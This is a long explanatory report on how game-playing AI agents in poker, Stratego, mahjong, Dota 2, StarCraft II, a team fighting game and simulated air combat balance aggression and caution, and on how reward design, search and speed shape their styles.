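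Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was its ability to mix its actions at random. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he told the university that humans try to do the same but "most people just can't" do it consistently. An opponent who cannot see the probabilities may mistake a rare bluff for a whim, although Pluribus makes it at a calculated rate.

Researchers can check such impressions for Pluribus because Brown and Sandholm released the hands from its main test, but the Libratus hands remain unpublished. *Rational AI* (2021) used the Pluribus hands to compare how the program and the 13 professionals responded to events that often trigger irrational play, and noted that some players appear to be mislabelled. A comparison of how often each professional bluffed or entered a hand would first have to identify the players correctly. It would also have to allow for most unusual situations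 arising in only a small number of hands.

The professionals who played Pluribus were under less financial pressure than usual because they could not lose money. They earned between $0.40 and $1.60 a hand, depending on their luck-corrected results. Every player began each hand with $10,000 in chips, regardless of earlier results. Brown and Sandholm argue that the players therefore had no incentive to avoid or seek risk. This makes the comparison with Pluribus fairer, since neither side had a bankroll to protect, but the professionals may play more cautiously with their own money.

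### Playing safe or playing the opponent

Pluribus did not adapt its strategy to how its opponents behaved. The simplified bluffing game shows what such a player gives up. Suppose an opponent calls a pot-sized bet only 40% of the time instead of the correct 50%. The balanced strategy bluffs once for every two winning hands, while an exploiting strategy might bluff once for every winning hand. The table gives the total gain, in pots, per winning hand.

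| Strategy | Opponent calls 40% of the time | Opponent calls every time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced: one bluff per two winning hands | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploiting: one bluff per winning hand | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The balanced player earns 1.5 pots however often the opponent calls, so it gains nothing from this mistake. Exploiting the mistake adds 0.1 pots but risks losing 0.5 if the opponent notices and starts calling every time. The exploiter would have to be right about the opponent more than five times in six to come out ahead.

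An equilibrium strategy wins in full-sized poker because humans make mistakes that lose chips against any sound opponent, such as calling with hands too weak to beat a bluff. Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for not adjusting to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses. The opponent can change strategy at any moment and take advantage of the adjustment, and existing methods need to see too many hands to identify a weakness, far more than humans need.

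According to *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023), professional players generally favour a mixture of equilibrium and exploitative play, while academic researchers have mostly pursued equilibrium. The paper suggests building a large public database of hands, so that a program could learn the average player's errors and exploit them without studying each opponent. Handicap modes in Go and chess programs that give odds similarly assume a certain kind of opponent. The case for exploitation is stronger at a table of six, where an equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee breaking even.

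Programs with an equilibrium style of play can still differ in how aggressive they look. *Preference-CFR* (2024) modified counterfactual regret minimization so that a program would prefer certain styles. One version called with many weak hands that experts and ordinary programs fold, and another raised more often with all kinds of hands. Experts had long dismissed the first style, known as "loose-passive", as a mistake, but it proved viable when the program also called with strong hands, because opponents could not tell them from the weak ones. Language models varied even more widely in *Poker Arena* (2026), from fewer than one bet or raise per call to more than three, though they are not superhuman players.

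### How solvers changed human poker

A solver is a program that calculates near-equilibrium play for a situation the user describes, including the hands each player might hold and a few allowed bet sizes. Brown says that all professionals now train with solvers. The players who lost to Libratus said they would use more overbets, which have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

Professionals have adopted Libratus's overbets, as they did AlphaGo's unusual moves, which suggests that the overbets were sound. Overbetting works only with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs, so copying the size of the bets is not enough. Because professionals now overbet more, a program that overbet as often as Libratus would look less aggressive beside them than Libratus did beside the professionals of 2017.

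### DeepNash in Stratego

Stratego is a board game in which two players, with 40 pieces each, try to capture each other's Flag. The players arrange their pieces in secret, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. The higher rank usually wins. A player can therefore bluff by advancing a weak piece as if it were strong. Each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10³³ ways, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em.

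DeepMind's DeepNash learned Stratego through self-play, with the sole aim of finding an equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it learned to bluff, to give up pieces for information and to "take gambles when needed". It also varied its starting arrangements so that opponents could not prepare for one of them. It learned to bluff without being trained to deceive because a player who never bluffs in a game with hidden pieces is easy to read, and so loses more often in self-play.

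DeepNash was strong but not superhuman. It won 42 of 50 games on a website in 2022, against opponents who did not know they were playing a program. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) says those opponents were far below the top level. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it won.

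### Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best humans at Stratego, and trained it for less than $8,000. Zewe (2026) reported in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that their work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had held the top ranking for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1.

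Niemeijer was in a good position to exploit any weakness in Ataraxos. The games were spread over three weeks, he earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw, and he knew that the program would not adapt to him. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the public archive of the games, notes that another former world champion considered this a large handicap for the program. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship.

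Ataraxos uses one neural network to arrange its pieces, another to move them, and a third to estimate what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program draws possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces from these estimates and plays each candidate move forward, with its own network controlling both sides. It then raises the probability of choosing the moves that turn out best.

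The size of that shift matters because, as one of the researchers told Zewe, the more a player bluffs, the more the opponent expects it and the less each bluff is worth. A search that picks the most successful move ignores this, because it treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed. Sokota and colleagues measured the effect by removing the term that keeps the search close to the network's original strategy.

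| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| Normal search | 2218 |
| Search that assumes all hidden arrangements are equally likely | 2148 |
| No search | 2095 |
| Search without the term that keeps it close to the network | 1733 |

Without the term, the program played far worse than it did with no search. It had found moves that exploited the habits of its own network, which it could model perfectly, but those moves failed against other opponents. This is an unusually clear example of the danger of tailoring play to one opponent.

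### Ataraxos's style

Human players told Sokota and colleagues that Ataraxos differed from top humans in both directions.

| Part of the game | Bolder than humans | More cautious than humans |
|---|---|---|
| Starting arrangement | Places valuable pieces at or near the front more often | Surrounds the Flag with Bombs in about two-thirds of games, though humans may do so as often |
| Bluffs | Makes some that humans consider far too risky | Makes others less often than humans do |
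| Opening | Takes gambles that humans find arrogant | Accepts a draw when advancing would lose on average |
| When behind | Harasses the opponent aggressively | Stalls to slow the opponent down |

The share of protected Flags comes from the program's own statistics, with no human figure for comparison. The other entries are players' impressions, and the players noticed the arrogant gambles in general, not only in the opening. Anyone could test these impressions by counting how often each behavior occurs in the archive, which contains all 20 games against Niemeijer.

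A draw is worth half a win, so a program that maximizes its expected score should stay where it is and accept a draw when it expects less than half a win from advancing. Ataraxos did this in its eleventh game against Niemeijer. Human players more often advance anyway, so they take more risk in that situation.

Players also said that Ataraxos seemed "preternaturally lucky", because its gambles kept succeeding and its pieces were always in the right places. An attack on an unknown piece looks like a guess to a human. If Ataraxos estimates an 80% chance that the piece is weaker than its own, the attack is still risky, but much less so than it looks. Good estimates cannot be the whole explanation, since replacing them with equal probabilities lowered the program's rating by only about 70 points. Ataraxos was also hard to read, which would have made its opponents guess wrong more often.

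The rules affect how much risk good play requires. Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game, gives each player only eight pieces, and playing it well takes more bluffing and risk-taking. Ataraxos won 31 games, drew 5 and lost 14 against Niemeijer, or 67% if a draw counts as half a win, compared with 85% in the full game. He had already played 50 games against a version without search, which may have helped him. But the smaller margin is also consistent with a game where even the stronger player has to take more chances.

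### Suphx and the fear of finishing last

In Japanese mahjong, four players draw and discard tiles, each trying to complete a winning hand. A player who discards the tile that completes an opponent's hand "deals in" and loses the full value of that hand in points to the opponent. On each turn, a player therefore chooses between building their own hand and discarding safe tiles. A game lasts several rounds, and total scores determine the players' final ranking, from first to fourth.

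Microsoft's Suphx first learned from human games and then improved through self-play. In 2019 it reached 10 dan on Tenhou, a Japanese website where very few humans have reached that rank. Li, Koyamada and colleagues described the program in *Suphx* (2020) and compared its results with those of humans who had also reached 10 dan.

| Player | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suphx | 29.3% | 27.5% | 24.4% | 18.7% |
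| Top humans | 28.0% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 20.5% |

Suphx's largest advantage was avoiding last place. It discarded the tile that completed an opponent's winning hand in 10.06% of rounds, compared with 11.42% and 12.16% for two earlier programs, but the comparison did not include a rate for the top humans. Its better defence did not reduce how often it finished first.

Tenhou's ranking system rewards this style. In a full-length game in the room where Suphx played, first place earns 75 ranking points, second earns 30 and third earns nothing. A 7-dan player loses 135 points for finishing fourth, and a 10-dan player loses 180. Suppose a 10-dan player is sure of second place but could try for first at the risk of finishing fourth. The gamble raises the player's expected ranking points only if it succeeds more than 82% of the time. If players were ranked by average finishing position, it would need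 to succeed only 67% of the time.

The designers also trained Suphx to value each round by its effect on the game's final result, not by the points won in that round. A player with a large lead in the last round may do best to let the player in last place win a low-scoring hand, which ends the game with the lead intact. This is the safest way to finish first, although it looks passive and even harmful when judged by that round alone.

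## Video game agents from OpenAI Five and AlphaStar onward, 2018 to 2026

Dota 2 and StarCraft II are played in real time, so good play takes speed and accuracy as well as judgement. OpenAI Five, which beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, struck its opponents as unusually aggressive. Scharre quotes one player as saying, "It felt like I was pressured at all times in the game". AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, reached the top league of human players the same year. Both programs controlled their units very precisely, so some of their attacks may have been less risky than they looked.

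### What OpenAI Five's training rewarded

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Three paths called lanes, guarded by towers, connect the bases. Each player controls one "hero", who gains gold and experience by killing enemies and spends the gold on items that make the hero stronger. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base, usually after about 45 minutes.

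OpenAI Five used a copy of the same neural network for each of its five heroes. It learned through self-play, with 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. By the 2019 match, it had played about 45,000 years of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019).

Wins are rare and distant in such a long game, so the designers also rewarded things that human players consider useful. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) lists them all, and these are some of the main ones.

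| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 for every hero on the team |
| Destroying one of the outermost towers | 2.25 for every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, which partly offsets the large reward for the gold and experience |
| Dying | −1 |
| Falling from full health to zero | −2 |

OpenAI Five's designers subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow so powerful that rewards late in the game would otherwise have dominated the learning.

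These rewards made early attacks on towers valuable in themselves. By the end of training, the agent discounted future rewards over a 14-minute horizon, so a reward t minutes away counted for about e^(−t/14) of its value. At the start of a game, destroying a tower ten minutes later was worth about 0.66 (2.25 × 0.6 × 0.49), while winning after 30 minutes was worth about 0.59 (5 × 0.12). Early in training the horizon was only one minute, so a win 30 minutes away counted for almost nothing.

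OpenAI Five was trained to maximize a reward that included more than winning, although most of what it was rewarded for also helps a team win. Berner and colleagues discovered by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero produced a version that won about 55% of its games against the original but earned about the same total reward. They think training had missed this improvement because the reward did not reflect it.

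### Early pressure

OpenAI Five tried to win before its opponents were ready. OpenAI (2018) reported in June that the system ambushed heroes who had advanced too far and gathered its team to destroy towers before the other side could organise a defence. It also gave early gold and experience to "support" heroes, who usually go without, so that the team's fighting strength peaked sooner. But one of its boldest habits, giving up its own team's safest lane to control the enemy's, was already standard among professionals.

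OpenAI Five became less reckless as it improved. Berner and colleagues, summarising accounts from human players, report that early versions fought large group battles instead of collecting resources. These versions won in under 20 minutes if they got ahead, but if the enemy avoided the early fights, they could not recover and lost games that often lasted over 45 minutes. Later versions still attacked aggressively when they had a large advantage, but avoided fights and gathered resources when behind.

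This caution can make sense even for a team that cares only about winning. A team that is behind after ten minutes of Dota can still catch up by collecting gold, so it does not need to gamble yet. Training also rewarded the agents for collecting gold whether or not they won.

Match lengths fit this description. Berner and colleagues list 20 games against strong human teams from August 2018 to April 2019. OpenAI Five won 15, with a median length of 25.5 minutes, and lost five, with a median of about 46 minutes. But the human team surrendered in seven of the wins, which shortened those games, and any much stronger team would tend to win quickly.

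Kill counts could be a misleading measure of this aggression. According to GosuGamers, in the second game of a public match in August 2018, the human team killed more heroes, but OpenAI Five kept destroying buildings and won.

### The match against OG

OpenAI Five beat the team OG 2–0 on April 13, 2019. OG had won the previous world championship, though one ranking based on match results placed it 11th at the time (Irpan, 2019).

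The Register (2019) reported that in the first game OpenAI Five killed an enemy hero within ten seconds, but its aggressive start in one lane then went badly. After about five minutes OG killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in close succession, and the program's estimated chance of winning fell. At around 18 minutes OpenAI Five killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its whole team in the middle lane and estimated a 95% chance of winning. It won after 38 minutes and took the second game in under 21.

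The program's most surprising habit was buying back dead heroes. A dead hero normally has to wait before returning to the game, but the player can pay gold to bring it back at once, which is called a "buyback". OpenAI Five did this early in the first game, and Upcomer's *OpenAI Five defeat Dota 2 champions OG in showmatch* says this helped it keep up the pressure. Player.One quotes a tweet about earlier test games by Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose".

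The reward may have encouraged these buybacks. OpenAI Five earned points for gaining gold and did not lose them when it spent the gold, so a buyback did not directly reduce its reward. A buyback does leave less gold for items later, but the agent gave less weight to later rewards. This could also explain why it readily used up items and abilities that take a long time to recharge, while humans tend to save them for a better opportunity. Its victories don't prove that the buybacks were sound, because a much stronger team can waste some gold and still win.

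### Fighting with little health left

According to Berner and colleagues, humans are often cautious when their hero is low on health, but OpenAI Five seemed very good at judging when attacking with such a hero was worth the risk.

The reward cannot explain this by ignoring the danger, because it made the last part of a hero's health the most valuable. Berner and colleagues valued a hero with a fraction x of full health at

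(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

and multiplied the change in this value by 2. Losing the first quarter of a hero's health therefore cost about 0.25, and losing the last quarter cost about 0.93, plus another point for dying. An attack with a weak hero had to promise a good deal in return.

A more likely reason is that OpenAI Five could estimate the danger better. At every step it received the exact health, position and attack strength of every unit its team could see. A human has to click around the screen to find some of this information. If a human thinks an enemy might survive two more hits and the program correctly predicts that one will be enough, the attack looks riskier to the human than it is. But the comparison rests on players' impressions, without a count of how often such attacks worked.

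### Effects of the restricted game

OpenAI Five played a simplified version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes in its final matches. A Dota 2 team normally shares one courier, a unit that delivers items and that the enemy can kill. Until August 2018, the simplified rules gave each hero its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says these extra couriers led to the program's "signature high-pressure playstyle". The couriers kept bringing healing items, so heroes could continue an attack when they would normally have had to retreat.

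OpenAI switched to a single courier shortly before two games against professionals that month, and OpenAI Five lost both. OpenAI did not blame the new rule for the losses. Eight months later, still with one courier, OpenAI Five attacked early against OG, so the extra couriers cannot be the only cause of its aggression. Training with them may still have had a lasting effect, because OpenAI kept training the same network. OpenAI also trained a second version, Rerun, from scratch under the final rules, and it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Comparing the timing of the two versions' first attacks would show how much of the style came from the old rules.

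The rewards had a clearer effect. At one stage the five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought anyone who came, which brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other lanes. In response, the designers assigned heroes to lanes at random during training and penalised them for leaving. A later test suggested that the penalty may not have been necessary.

Berner and colleagues also trained a small version of OpenAI Five that earned rewards only for winning. It easily beat a hand-written program and learned to coordinate fights late in the game, but it played the early game less well. Agents can therefore learn to fight as a group from a reward for winning alone, while attacking early may depend more on the additional rewards. This version was far weaker than the one that beat OG, so it is unknown whether more training would have made it attack early too.

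OpenAI banned one risky item, the Divine Rapier, which is powerful but falls to the ground when its owner dies, so the enemy can pick it up. Rerun became weaker when it began using the Rapier and improved again after the ban. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards so variable that the network could not learn reliable values. The Rapier was also excluded from the match against OG.

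OpenAI Five also didn't always adjust its aggression to the situation. In the third game of the August 2018 match, the audience deliberately chose a poor set of heroes for it. The program estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% (OpenAI, 2018) and lost after 36 minutes. Scharre says it used its familiar tactics even though they didn't suit these heroes. This is a counterexample to his broader view that game-playing agents match their aggression to the situation.

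Few opponents found a way to exploit OpenAI Five's style. Over four days in April 2019, it won 99.4% of 7,257 public games against 3,193 teams. Humans abandoned 3,140 of these games, which counted as wins for the program. Excluding those games, it won 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so some beat it more than once.

### How AlphaStar learned

In StarCraft II, two players each command an army and try to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. They build workers to collect resources, which they spend on buildings and fighting units. Each plays one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. A player who attacks early gives up economic growth and may fall behind if the attack fails.

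Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar began by imitating humans. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe training it to predict players' actions in 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players. It then improved by playing other agents, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discount for wins that took longer. This reward was much closer to a win-probability objective than OpenAI Five's.

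During this second stage, training penalized AlphaStar when its choices differed too much from those of the imitation network. That network served as a human anchor, a model of human play that training keeps an agent close to. AlphaStar also sometimes earned extra rewards for following the order of construction from a randomly chosen human game.

In smaller tests, an AlphaStar agent that learned without human data reached a rating of only 149, below the 418 of the game's weakest built-in opponent. Starting from the imitation network raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty for departing from that network raised it to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540. AlphaStar's style is therefore weaker evidence than AlphaZero's of how an agent plays without human influence.

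### The league

Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in StarCraft, because one strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. To avoid this, DeepMind trained its agents against a "league" of opponents, which grew to almost 900 saved agents over 44 days.

The main agents, one for each race, had to do well against everyone. For half of their games, the league chose past opponents with a probability proportional to

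(1 − x)^p

where x is the main agent's chance of beating that opponent, and a larger p concentrates training on the hardest ones. With p = 2, a main agent would meet an opponent that it beats half the time 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. Most of the remaining games were ordinary self-play.

Other agents in the league, called main exploiters, trained to defeat the current main agents. Main exploiters did not have to beat anyone else, so they could rely on a surprise attack that would fail against a prepared opponent. Another kind, league exploiters, looked for weaknesses shared by all the agents. The exploiters resemble the adversary that beat a fixed copy of KataGo, but AlphaStar's main agents kept training against the exploiters and learned to defend themselves. In smaller tests, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

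The league included agents trained to exploit other agents' weaknesses, in order to make the final agents more robust. When AlphaStar later played humans online, it had no information about who they were and could not prepare for their weaknesses.

### The games against TLO and MaNa

In December 2018 AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind showed the games in January 2019. The conditions favoured AlphaStar, which played only as Protoss on a single map, and TLO was not playing his usual race. The program could also see details anywhere on the visible map without moving a camera, and it had looser limits on its actions than the later version.

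Scharre says agents in StarCraft II and Dota 2 relied heavily on their skill at controlling small groups of units, perhaps at the expense of long-term planning. AlphaStar moved units elsewhere once they were no longer needed for an attack, instead of waiting for the enemy to strike them. TLO said AlphaStar used strategies he had not thought of.

Humans also attack to make their opponents err. Scharre quotes MaNa as saying that the games made him realise how much his play "relies on forcing mistakes". An attack that does little damage can still be worthwhile if it makes a human opponent panic or look away from something important, but it gains less against an agent that makes fewer such errors.

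MaNa won a later live game against an early prototype that had to use the in-game camera. One loss by a prototype is weak evidence of AlphaStar's usual style.

### Grandmaster, but not superhuman

For the 2019 paper, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's official online service, with a camera view and stricter action limits. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. All three were at Grandmaster level, the highest league, and above 99.8% of ranked players.

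The best professionals were still stronger than AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues estimated TLO's rating at 6,334 from his 200 most recent games. By their rating formula, AlphaStar would beat a player with that rating about 46% of the time as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. The final version therefore provides evidence about a very strong agent, but not strictly a superhuman one. Each human opponent also faced it without preparation, so the result does not show how well it would have done against players who could study it over many games.

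### Speed and precision

Better control of units can make it reasonable to attack with fewer units than the opponent has. In Lanchester's square law, a simple model of ranged combat, an army's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. Suppose nine units attack ten. If better control makes the attacker's units 50% more effective than the defender's, the attacker has a strength of about 122 against 100 and wins with about four units left. A human who copied the attack with units only as effective as the defender's would have a strength of 81 and lose all nine, while about four of the defenders would survive.

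OpenAI Five had several advantages of this kind. In the August 2018 match it was good at starting fights "with precision and speed", according to PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*. Its five networks were copies of each other and received nearly the same information, which helped them strike together. Scharre adds that they could combine their attacks to deal exactly the damage needed.

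OpenAI Five still attacked early after its reactions were slowed to close to human speed, so fast reactions alone do not explain its aggression. It took 80 milliseconds on average to respond to an event in June 2018 and 217 milliseconds by the time it played OG, while a typical human takes about 250 milliseconds to react to something visible. It still had other advantages, such as exact information and coordination.

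The limits on AlphaStar were tighter in some respects. It could issue at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on the race, compared with 234 to 317 for humans, and its fastest bursts were slower than theirs. It took about 110 milliseconds to carry out an action after observing the game, and it waited another 370 on average between observations. TLO, who advised DeepMind and co-authored the paper, thought its control was excellent but not superhuman.

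These numbers do not make the comparison completely fair, because a human's action count includes many repeated or unnecessary clicks, while an agent can make every action useful and place it exactly. Agents' precise gunshots in simulated air combat raise the same problem.

Vinyals and colleagues trained agents with different action limits. Halving the limit hardly changed an agent's rating (1,536 compared with 1,540), but much stricter limits made agents weaker. Surprisingly, a looser limit also made them weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents with the looser limit may have learned finer control of units instead of varied strategies. If so, speed affects which attacks an agent learns to make as well as how well it carries them out. Comparing the time of the first attack at each limit would test this.

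Faster play can also work for humans. OpenAI's earlier program for one-against-one Dota played fast, and professionals trained against it for months. The commentator Blitz told OpenAI that everyone had since adapted to keep up. Since humans could adopt the faster pace, it cannot have depended entirely on the program's reactions. However, one-against-one games lack the group fights that made OpenAI Five look so aggressive.

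### Fight or flight in Bleeding Edge

Most accounts of aggression in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar come from spectators and opponents. *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games* (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) uses a more systematic method to compare humans with an AI agent in Bleeding Edge, a fighting game between teams of four.

Sharma and colleagues looked for moments when a player could either fight or flee, such as when an enemy in good health was nearby. They then calculated the probability that the player would do each in the moments that followed. This is fairer than counting attacks, because a player who rarely meets an enemy has few chances to attack. They repeated the calculation for four kinds of situation and used the results to place players on a map where those with similar behaviour are close together. They used similar methods to compare exploring with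 going straight for an objective, and playing alone with playing near others.

| Behaviour | Humans | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fight or flight | Fled more than they fought, but some fought much more than others | Almost always fled, with little variation |
| Explore or exploit | Mostly went straight for objectives, with clear differences between players | About equally likely to do either, with no clear groups |
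| Time spent playing alone | About 44% with one character | About 70% |

The agent was a proof of concept and was not superhuman. It learned to predict controller inputs from 7,907 hours of recorded human play and had no reward for winning. The fight-flight comparison covered 637 games by 123 people and 116 one-minute runs by the agent. All the runs came from the same trained model, so it is not surprising that they varied less than games by different people. A fairer test of uniformity would compare the group of people with many separately trained agents, or the agent with one person over many games.

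The definitions also made a clumsy player look timid. A player had to deal damage to count as fighting, but only had to move away from a nearby enemy to count as fleeing. An agent that attacked and missed would not count as fighting, while a superhuman agent with perfect aim could look more aggressive than a human who attacked just as often. Counting all attempted attacks, including misses, would separate the choice to fight from the skill to do it well.

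Researchers could apply this corrected measure to OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, since OpenAI and DeepMind released recordings of their games against humans. For example, they could find every moment when a hero with less than a quarter of its health was near an enemy, then compare how often OpenAI Five and OG's players attacked and how often their heroes survived.

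## Air combat and racing agents, 2020 to 2026

In air combat and racing, attacking can lead to a collision, and designers decide how heavily to penalize an agent for one. In August 2020, an agent built by Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. It won mainly by flying straight at him and shooting, which human pilots are not allowed to do in training because the two aircraft could collide.

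The match ended the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Eight teams had spent less than a year training agents for one-on-one combat at close range. The human pilot, call sign "Banger", had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) credits the agent's victory to "aggressive and precise maneuvers". Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) called the agent "extremely aggressive".

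### The simulated dogfight

DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* how they built the arena around JSBSim, an open-source flight simulator. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) explain the rules from the perspective of Lockheed Martin, whose agent came second.

An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree cone in front of its nose. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

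(3000 − d) / 2500

An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

This formula rewards flying close to the opponent. In a head-on pass at constant speed, with perfect aim, about half of the possible damage comes between 1,250 feet and the 500-foot limit. An agent that turned away at 1,250 feet to be safe would give up that half.

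The agents received the exact position, speed, orientation and health of the other aircraft, information that real pilots never have, as Aviation Today (2020) noted. The organisers designed the display in Banger's virtual reality headset to give him matching information, but he still had to read and interpret it. The simulation also let him make turns at nine times the force of gravity without the physical strain that can make a pilot black out in a real aircraft.

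### What 5–0 and 15–0 count

Most accounts give the score as 5–0, counting dogfights. Scharre gives 15–0 in an article on AI's advantages in war but doesn't say what that score counts. It probably counts valid uses of the gun in the same match. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander's Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counted 15 by the agent over the five fights and none by the human.

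Winning all five fights is weak evidence of the agent's exact strength, because an agent with a 55% chance of winning each fight would win all five about one time in twenty. The gun count is clearer evidence that the agent was superior, but it is an imperfect measure of aggression because it leaves out attacks that missed. The measure of fighting in Bleeding Edge had the same problem.

Banger lost the first four fights quickly. In the fifth, he turned away sharply to avoid the early head-on passes and survived longer, but he still did not hit the agent.

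### Why human pilots avoid the shot

Training rules forbid head-on gunshots, so pilots get no practice at them. The U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-214* (2022), an edition of its training rules issued after the match, requires aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart in most daytime air-to-air training. Pilots must also stop any gun attack from the target's front quarter once they are within 9,000 feet. The simulated gun reached only 3,000 feet, so a pilot who followed this rule would break off long before the gun could do damage.

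The Navy commander described a similar ban in 2020 and said that most pilots therefore don't think of the shot as they approach an opponent. He also considered it unlikely to hit. In a head-on pass, a pilot has about three seconds to track the target, judge the shot and fire while avoiding a collision. Banger's restraint may have come from habits that protect pilots in training and from a realistic view of how well a human can aim.

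Heron's agent could aim much better. Ben Bell, an engineer at Heron, told Aviation Today that it adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while most competitors' agents seemed to adjust theirs about 50 times. He thought the slower rate produced smoother flight and forced the agent to line up shots that would stay on target for the next few seconds.

This precision made the attack less risky than it looked to a human pilot, and the agent took no hits against Banger. Similar attacks were riskier against other agents that could also aim well. Heron's agent beat the one from Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semifinal and Lockheed's 16–4 in the final. Bell told Sandboxx News, in *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, that both aircraft in the final often pointed at each other and did damage, and that Heron won many of these exchanges when Lockheed's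 aim was off by a degree.

### An aircraft with nothing to lose

A simulated aircraft can also take head-on shots because it has no pilot to protect. Pope and colleagues do not list a collision between the aircraft among the ways a fight could end, although an aircraft that flew too low lost the fight.

Scharre points out that nobody programmed Heron's agent to attack head-on. The rewards Pope and colleagues used for Lockheed's agent show how training can produce such a tactic. Their agent contained three separately trained neural networks, and a fourth network selected one of them ten times a second.

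| Network | What its rewards encouraged |
|---|---|
| Control zone | Getting behind the opponent, where it cannot easily escape or shoot back |
| Aggressive shooter | Gunshots from any direction, with extra reward at close range |
| Conservative shooter | Gunshots from any direction, with the same reward over most of the gun's range |

The two shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, because their rewards did not depend on being behind the opponent. Only the control-zone network had a penalty for getting too close. The penalty applied when it was chasing from behind, to stop it from overshooting.

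The penalty for flying low reached half its full strength at 1,300 feet, which gave the agent a 300-foot margin above the 1,000-foot limit. In 300 test fights against three opponents, the version that Lockheed entered in the final lost 57 times to gunfire and never by dropping below the limit. The agent was therefore careful about altitude, where a violation would have lost it the fight. The shooters were not trained with a comparable penalty for head-on collisions.

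Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, taking aggressive shots from the front and side. Head-on attacks were therefore not unique to Heron's training method.

### Aggression and caution in the same agent

The names of Lockheed's two shooters, "aggressive" and "conservative", simplify how they behaved. The aggressive shooter took the most damaging shots, even if they left it open to a counterattack, while the conservative one tried to stay where it could keep scoring. But in defence, the conservative shooter tried equally hard to escape gunfire whatever the distance. Pope and colleagues describe it as the more aggressive evader.

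Against the two most aggressive versions of the full agent, the conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights per set of 100, while the aggressive shooter won 19. Against the three most defensive versions, each won about 22.

By the designers' measures, the version entered in the final was among both the most aggressive and the most defensive versions. It won unusually many fights by gunfire and lost unusually few. These measures also reflect skill, so they do not show that the agent was especially prone to attacking.

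### How a penalty changes the decision

Bell told Sandboxx News that Heron's agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself. He said that when the two aircraft met and neither had an initial advantage, the agent would attack even if it estimated only a 51% chance of a kill.

Bell's threshold follows from a simple calculation. Suppose an attack ends with one aircraft shot down, and breaking off scores zero for both sides. If the agent's designers set the penalty for being shot down at k times the reward for a kill, the agent should attack when its chance of winning is above k / (1 + k).

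| Cost of being shot down, compared with the value of a kill | Lowest chance of success at which the agent attacks |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 75% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |

An agent with the same flying skill can look bold or timid depending on the weight it gives to its own safety. Bell said that Heron could increase this weight in its agent, which might make human pilots more comfortable flying with it.

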